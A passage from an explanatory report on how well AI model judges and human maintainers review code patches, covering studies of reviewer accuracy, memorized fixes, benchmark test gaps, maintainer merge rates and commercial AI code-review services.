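The feedback on accepted patches also contained useful warnings. In the 111 acceptances mentioned earlier, which come from these reviews, the reviewer named the relevant defect but approved the patch anyway. Opus at high effort named the defect in 22 of its rejections and 14 of its acceptances, so its comments identified what was wrong with 36 of the 55 wrong patches, although it rejected only 30 patches.

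A system could ask a developer to look at every accepted patch whose feedback raises a functional concern. This would catch more wrong patches, but the study doesn't show how many correct patches it would also flag, because Shen and colleagues didn't classify the feedback on correct patches that the reviewers accepted.

### When the issue doesn't ask for what the test checks

A reviewer may point out a defect and still accept the patch on the grounds that the issue doesn't require the behaviour the patch gets wrong. That could often be reasonable. Suppose the official fix for the tag function uses `strip()`, and a model strengthens the tests by adding a case with a tab before the tag. A patch that used `strip(" ")` would fail the new test, although the user complained only about spaces.

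Shen and colleagues corrected some labels of this kind after collecting the reviews. They reclassified eight patches as correct, seven because the failing test depended on an unspecified detail, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test was broken. They also reclassified three patches as wrong after finding inputs that the official fix handled and the patches didn't. The first author already knew the results when making the final decisions, which could have biased the labels in the reviewers' favor. At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches under the corrected labels, compared with 55% under the original ones.

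The corrected labels are still open to question. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It answered yes for only six of the 55 wrong patches and no for 32. The table shows how many patches in each group Opus accepted as a reviewer.

| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Accepted at low effort | Accepted at high effort |
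|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| No failing test, but shown wrong by inspection | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without the 32 doubtful patches, Opus accepted 13 of the remaining 23 (57%) at low effort and 8 (35%) at high effort. That difference is no longer statistically significant, and neither are the differences for Sonnet and Haiku at the study's threshold. Extra effort may still help, but 23 patches are too few to establish that.

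At high effort, Opus rejected 15 of the 32 doubtful patches. If all 32 are correct, its false alarms would rise from 2 of 35 correct patches to 17 of 67, or 25%, and it would miss about a third of the wrong patches. If they are wrong, Opus rejects few correct patches but misses almost half of the wrong ones. A single model classified the patches after the Opus reviews were complete, so people would need to repeat the classification before anyone could choose between these readings.

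The benchmark's original tests have a similar problem. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for tests that would reject a reasonable fix. Both models flagged the tests for 23% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. One Django issue is about a date field that crashes when a user submits an enormous number. The test requires the result to be exactly `"0-0-0"`, a value that doesn't appear in the issue.

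Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the flagged tests and ran them on 2,186 patches that had failed. The loosened tests accepted 61% of them. Some of those could be wrong, because loosening a test can also weaken it. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

When a judge disagrees with the benchmark's tests, its verdict may therefore be the better one.

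### Remembering the official fix

OpenAI had found that leading models have memorized some of the official fixes. Shen and colleagues tested Opus for this by giving it only the text of each issue and asking it to write the official fix. Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't appear in the issue text. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced all such lines.

Opus accepted wrong patches more often when it could reproduce the whole official fix, although one might expect that ability to help it detect patches that fall short of the fix.

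| Effort | Wrong patches accepted, fix fully recalled | Wrong patches accepted, fix partly recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 54% |
| Medium | 64% | 27% |
| High | 57% | 31% |

The reviews themselves showed the same pattern. Claude coders marked reviews in which memory of the fix seemed decisive or appeared in the final reasons. In these reviews, the reviewers accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the other reviews.

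Opus may have recognised a patch as similar to the fix it remembered and checked it less carefully. But the study doesn't show that memory caused the mistakes, because issues with well-remembered fixes may also be harder to review. The groups are also small, with 28 and 26 patches, and a second run of the memory test would have moved seven of the 54 to the other group.

The researchers didn't run the memory test on Sonnet or Haiku. They also had no comparable set of new, private bugs, so it isn't clear whether Opus would do better or worse on code it had never seen.

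### Predicting test results without running the code

The Claude 5.5 reviewers could run code, but this requires a working environment for each repository, which can take a lot of work to set up. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (2025), Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid that work by having Claude 3 Opus read a patch and one of the benchmark's hidden tests, then predict whether the patch would pass. The system counted a patch as successful if the model predicted a pass on every test.

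Claude 3 Opus predicted 84.8% of the individual test results correctly. But about 85% of the tests passed, so a critic that always predicted a pass would have done just as well. Even after the researchers treated uncertain predictions on long tests as failures, the model identified only about one in ten of the tests that actually failed.

For whole patches, the predictions were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 35.3% when the model saw only the issue and the patch. Yadavally and colleagues conclude that critics without reference tests aren't very useful. However, the two figures don't seem to use the same labels. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 69% of the patches counted as successful for the first figure and only about 31% for the second. Always predicting success would therefore have been almost as accurate as the model in both cases.

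The newer reviewers did much better at finding wrong patches, even though they never saw the hidden tests and the patches had already passed them. The two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from running code and how much from better models.

Actual test results can help a reviewer a great deal. GPT-4.1 judged every patch correctly when it received the official results, but a new bug has no official results.

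## Human reviewers and maintainers compared with model judges

Tests, even strengthened ones, check only what code does when it runs. Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's shared code, also have to read, extend and repair that code later, so they may reject a patch that passes every test.

### What maintainers check besides behaviour

Suppose a third patch for the tag function adds a `TagParser` class and 80 lines of code but returns the same lists as Patch A. No test of the function's output could distinguish the two, but most maintainers would merge Patch A. They might also object to a patch that duplicates a helper function the library already has, or one that reformats unrelated files. Sometimes they want no patch at all, for instance because another program relies on the spaces.

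Much of what maintainers know about an issue isn't in the bug report. OpenAI notes that issues and merged changes in open-source projects often result from long discussions between maintainers and contributors, so the issue description, the code and the tests don't always match. A model judge given only the issue and the patch has little of that history.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that tries to score what maintainers care about. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped write 150 tasks for their own projects and set out what they would require before merging a solution. Besides fixing the problem, a patch may have to:

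- leave existing features working
- pass the project's build and style checks
- include tests that fail on the old code
- change only what it needs to change
- follow the project's conventions and be easy to read

A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

One task was to write a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. Under the task's requirements, this is a reason to reject the patch.

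Opus 4.8 had the highest scores when the benchmark came out in June 2026, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent and doesn't plan to publish the tasks. Maintainers wrote the requirements, but a language model is used to grade whether a patch meets the ones about code quality. The task writers tested the grading with bad solutions designed to pass and good but unusual ones that it might reject. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the model's marks agree with a maintainer's, so the benchmark can't show how well a model judge can replace a maintainer.

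### Passing patches that maintainers would not merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives the best direct evidence of how maintainers treat agents' patches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and about nine in ten patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

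The maintainers worked in GitHub, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

The same maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. To allow for this, METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

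Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Merge rates were 24 percentage points below test scores on average, and 35 points below without the adjustment.

Because the 68% comes from 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The human fixes also had the advantage of having already been through a review, and the maintainers may have recognised some of them.

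The baseline was low because maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes, but many of these rejections were apparently requests for a last small change. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human fixes averaged about 90%. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, agents' adjusted scores were still about half of their test scores, so requests for small final changes don't explain the gap.

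The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality. The first two reasons partly reflect failures of the tests, as did the wrong patches that SWE-ABS exposed. Tests don't measure code quality, and its share of the rejections varied by model. The merge rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models.

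The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and suggests that better prompting might close much of it. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so current agents may also do better.

Even a selector that always chose a patch that passes the hidden tests would often choose one that maintainers would send back. METR didn't have a model judge review the patches that maintainers reviewed, so it's unknown whether a judge could have identified those the maintainers liked.

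### A judge checked against engineers' verdicts

Meta compared a model judge with its own engineers. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, describe an agent that starts from a failing test and writes a patch to make it pass. A passing patch can still be one that engineers would dislike, for example because it uses an outdated library, so a judge screens each patch before anyone reviews it. The judge is a fairly small model based on Llama, and its prompt contains ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. It assesses one patch at a time, giving a reason and a verdict, so it filters patches rather than choosing between them.

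Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The paper's summary table attaches the judge's precision and recall to the wrong classes, but the counts in the text make it possible to reconstruct the results:

| | Engineers: acceptable | Engineers: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 46 | 115 |
| Judge rejected | 11 | 72 |

Of the 83 patches the judge rejected, 72 were unacceptable, a precision of 87%, which is the figure the paper emphasises. But 77% of all the patches were unacceptable, so rejecting patches at random would have been right almost as often. The judge rejected only 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches, a recall of 39%. Screening raised the share of acceptable patches from 23% to 29%.

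That may still suit Meta's purpose. The team wanted to spare engineers some bad patches without losing many good ones, and the judge discarded about one good patch in five. But the judge would be of little use for deciding which patches to merge.

The agent then ran on real test failures from February to April 2025. It sent engineers 1,589 patches, and they reviewed 1,285 and merged 405, about a quarter of those sent. Maddila and colleagues take this as a sign that the checks, including the judge, remove poor patches early. But every patch also had to pass the failing test and Meta's wider automatic testing, and the team doesn't report results from a period without the judge, so the judge's contribution to the merge rate is unknown.

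The engineers' comments show that whether they accept a patch often depends on facts outside it. In a sample of 100 comments, 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Another 11 pointed out that the agent didn't understand the production environment. One of its patches would have removed a setting that was still in use. Another 6 were about whether to change the program or the test, since sometimes the program was right and the test was out of date.

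A judge cannot tell from the patch alone that someone else has already fixed the test. Meta handled this with simple rules, such as checking whether an engineer had already attached a fix to the task.

Engineers also found value in patches they wouldn't merge. In 19 of the comments, they described a partly correct patch as useful, for example because it pointed to the right file or started a discussion about the underlying design.

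### What developers prefer and what judges prefer

Some programming tools show developers two answers and record which one they pick. These choices are easier to collect than maintainers' verdicts. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested whether 13 model judges could predict them. They used about 500 pairs from each of three settings: code completions in an editor, edits a developer requested in words, and answers in a chat. None of the settings involved patches to a whole repository, and the typical pair of edits differed by only nine lines.

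Each judge compared every pair in both orders. For each setting, the table first shows the best result only on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict both times, then the best result from a general-purpose model on all pairs. The last column shows how often the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice on 30 examples.

| Setting | Best judge, consistent verdicts only | Best general-purpose model, all pairs | Human annotators |
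|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | 56.1% | 41.6% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

Even on consistent verdicts, the best judges were only 6 to 18 points above chance. But the human annotators didn't predict the developers' choices perfectly either, which suggests that many of these choices depended on taste or on something only the developer knew. With 30 examples, the human figures have a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so people may have no advantage over the judges in chat.

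Mittal and colleagues report that general-purpose models score 8 to 24 points lower on all pairs than on consistent verdicts, and they attribute the gap to position bias. Their results also include a larger gap for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 66.8% in chat on consistent verdicts and 27.8% on all pairs. The all-pairs measure apparently counts a verdict as wrong if it changes with the order. If so, random guessing would score 25%, the 41.6% for edits is above chance, and the gap mostly reflects how many verdicts changed. GPT-5 would then have failed to give a stable verdict on about 14% of completions, and DeepSeek-R1 on about 38%.

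To find out what the developers and the judges favoured, the researchers listed qualities for each setting, such as clarity or error handling. A model marked which answer in each pair had more of each quality. The researchers then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared how much weight each quality received.

- In completions, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was functional and logical, and less to whether it was explicit and clear.
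- In requested edits, the judges again gave clarity too little weight.
- In chat, the judges favoured explanation, while developers preferred shorter answers that dealt with the details of their own problem.

One developer wanted a function that counts, for each day, how long a stock's price had stayed at or below that day's level. One completion handled the first day on a separate line, while the other covered every day in a single loop. The developer chose the first, but five of the eight model judges that gave a consistent verdict chose the second.

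A developer who accepts a completion has probably not tested it, so a judge that disagrees because it gives more weight to whether the code works might make better choices. The chat result is a greater concern for patch selection, because a judge that gives more weight to explanation than developers do could favour a patch that comes with a long one.

### Does it matter who wrote the patch?

People also have biases when they choose between patches. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether reviewers care that a model wrote the code. Their analysis covers 93 people: 79 master's students, mostly from software security courses, and 14 professionals from three companies.

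Each participant looked at four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, with two patches for each. GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. Every patch passed the tests for its vulnerability, and the researchers had checked each one by hand. Participants chose the better patch and explained why. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two patches and an LLM the other, and let them change their minds.

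| Participants | Switched when told their choice was by a person | Switched when told their choice was by an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6%) | 30 of 158 (19%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

The label clearly affected the students. The professionals switched equally often regardless of the label, but 14 people are too few to show that experience protects against the bias. Their results are compatible with either no effect or one as large as the students'.

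The experiment had no group that reconsidered without learning who had written the patches, so it can't separate distrust of models from trust in people. More of the written answers expressed trust in people, however. The label read only "LLM", and naming a well-known model might have had a different effect. Both patches were sound, so the switches did no harm, and the study doesn't show whether people would give up a correct patch for a wrong one because of a label.

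Participants mentioned the label in only 101 of the 372 answers explaining their final choice. In 36 of those, they said it made no difference, and none of those 36 choices changed. Of the 44 choices that did change, 25 came with an explanation that didn't mention the label. Some of these participants may have noticed something on a second look, and others may have responded to the label without saying so.

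In their first explanations, written before they saw any label, participants mentioned security in 45% of answers, ease of understanding in 36%, handling of errors and existing behaviour in 31%, and ease of maintenance in 20%. When they had to trade one quality for another, they generally put security ahead of readability. The professionals mentioned ease of understanding most often, at 43%, followed by security at 27%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals trusted the tests to cover correctness and concentrated on other qualities.

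At the end, 86% of participants rated readability as a strong influence on them and 82% said the same of comments, compared with 43% for the number of changed lines. People may therefore be open to the same kind of influence as model judges.

### Working with a model critic

A person and a model often review code together. OpenAI studied this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). For part of the training, contractors inserted bugs into programs, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. Like most of the reviewers in later experiments, CriticGPT examined one answer at a time.

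The critic caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They helped mainly by discarding the critic's bad complaints rather than by finding bugs it had missed.

The models and tasks have changed since then, and CriticGPT reviewed answers to programming questions, not patches to large repositories. The division of labour also depends on people recognising a false complaint, which is harder when the explanation is persuasive. The studies by METR and Meta don't test this kind of teamwork, because METR's maintainers had no model to help them and Meta's judge decided before an engineer saw the patch.

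### Cursor's judge for parallel agents

Cursor, a code editor, lets users run several agents on the same task at once. According to Cursor's *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*, version 2.2 has a judge that waits until every agent has finished, compares their whole solutions and recommends one. A comment on the winning agent explains the choice.

In the discussion below the announcement, a user asked whether the judge prefers small changes or a particular coding style. Someone, apparently from Cursor staff, replied that the judge analyses the logic of each solution and explores the code base to confirm that the solution is correct. It doesn't specifically select for small size, good style, sound architecture or low cost. Except for cost, these are close to the qualities that maintainers find lacking when they reject patches that pass the tests, so a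 developer would have to check for them separately.

Of the several users who wanted something other than a single winning patch, one asked for a judge that would combine the best parts of each solution, and another was already doing this by hand with a strong model. DeepSeek did badly at combining patches in the PatchFusion experiments, so this approach may be riskier than it sounds.

Cursor 3 changed the judge's role from recommending a winner to helping the user compare solutions. Its `/best-of-n` command runs the same task with several models, and Cursor describes a parent agent that comments on the results so that the user can pick the best. Neither announcement reports how often the judge picked a correct solution, how often users agreed with it, or whether it saved them time.

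### Anthropic's reviewers for Claude Code

Anthropic uses models to review changes one at a time. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announces a service that sends a team of agents to examine each pull request (a proposal to merge a change). Anthropic says it runs the system on nearly all of its own pull requests because code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and many changes were getting only a quick look. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* (2026), the agents search for bugs in parallel and then verify what they find to reduce false alarms.

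The service doesn't approve changes, according to Noqta's *Claude Code Review*, a third-party summary. A person makes that decision, as at Meta. A review costs $15 to $25 on average. That is more than 100 times what Shen and colleagues paid for a high-effort review by Claude Opus 5.5, though their patches were probably much smaller than many pull requests.

Noqta also reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. If that's right, the rate is far lower than the rate of invented objections in many experiments. But an engineer who ignores a doubtful finding may never mark it, so the real share of false findings could be higher. The figure also doesn't count bugs the reviewers miss, and it comes from the company that sells the service.

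At Anthropic, Claude models now often both write and review the code. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code the company merges and has also become its primary reviewer. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works through Slack, lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product-engineering pull requests.

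These figures show how much Anthropic relies on the arrangement, not how well it works. To measure the reviewers' effect, the company would have to compare similar changes with and without their comments and count the bugs that reached users. Repeating the comparison with another developer's model as the reviewer would show whether Claude overlooks mistakes because it tends to make the same ones.
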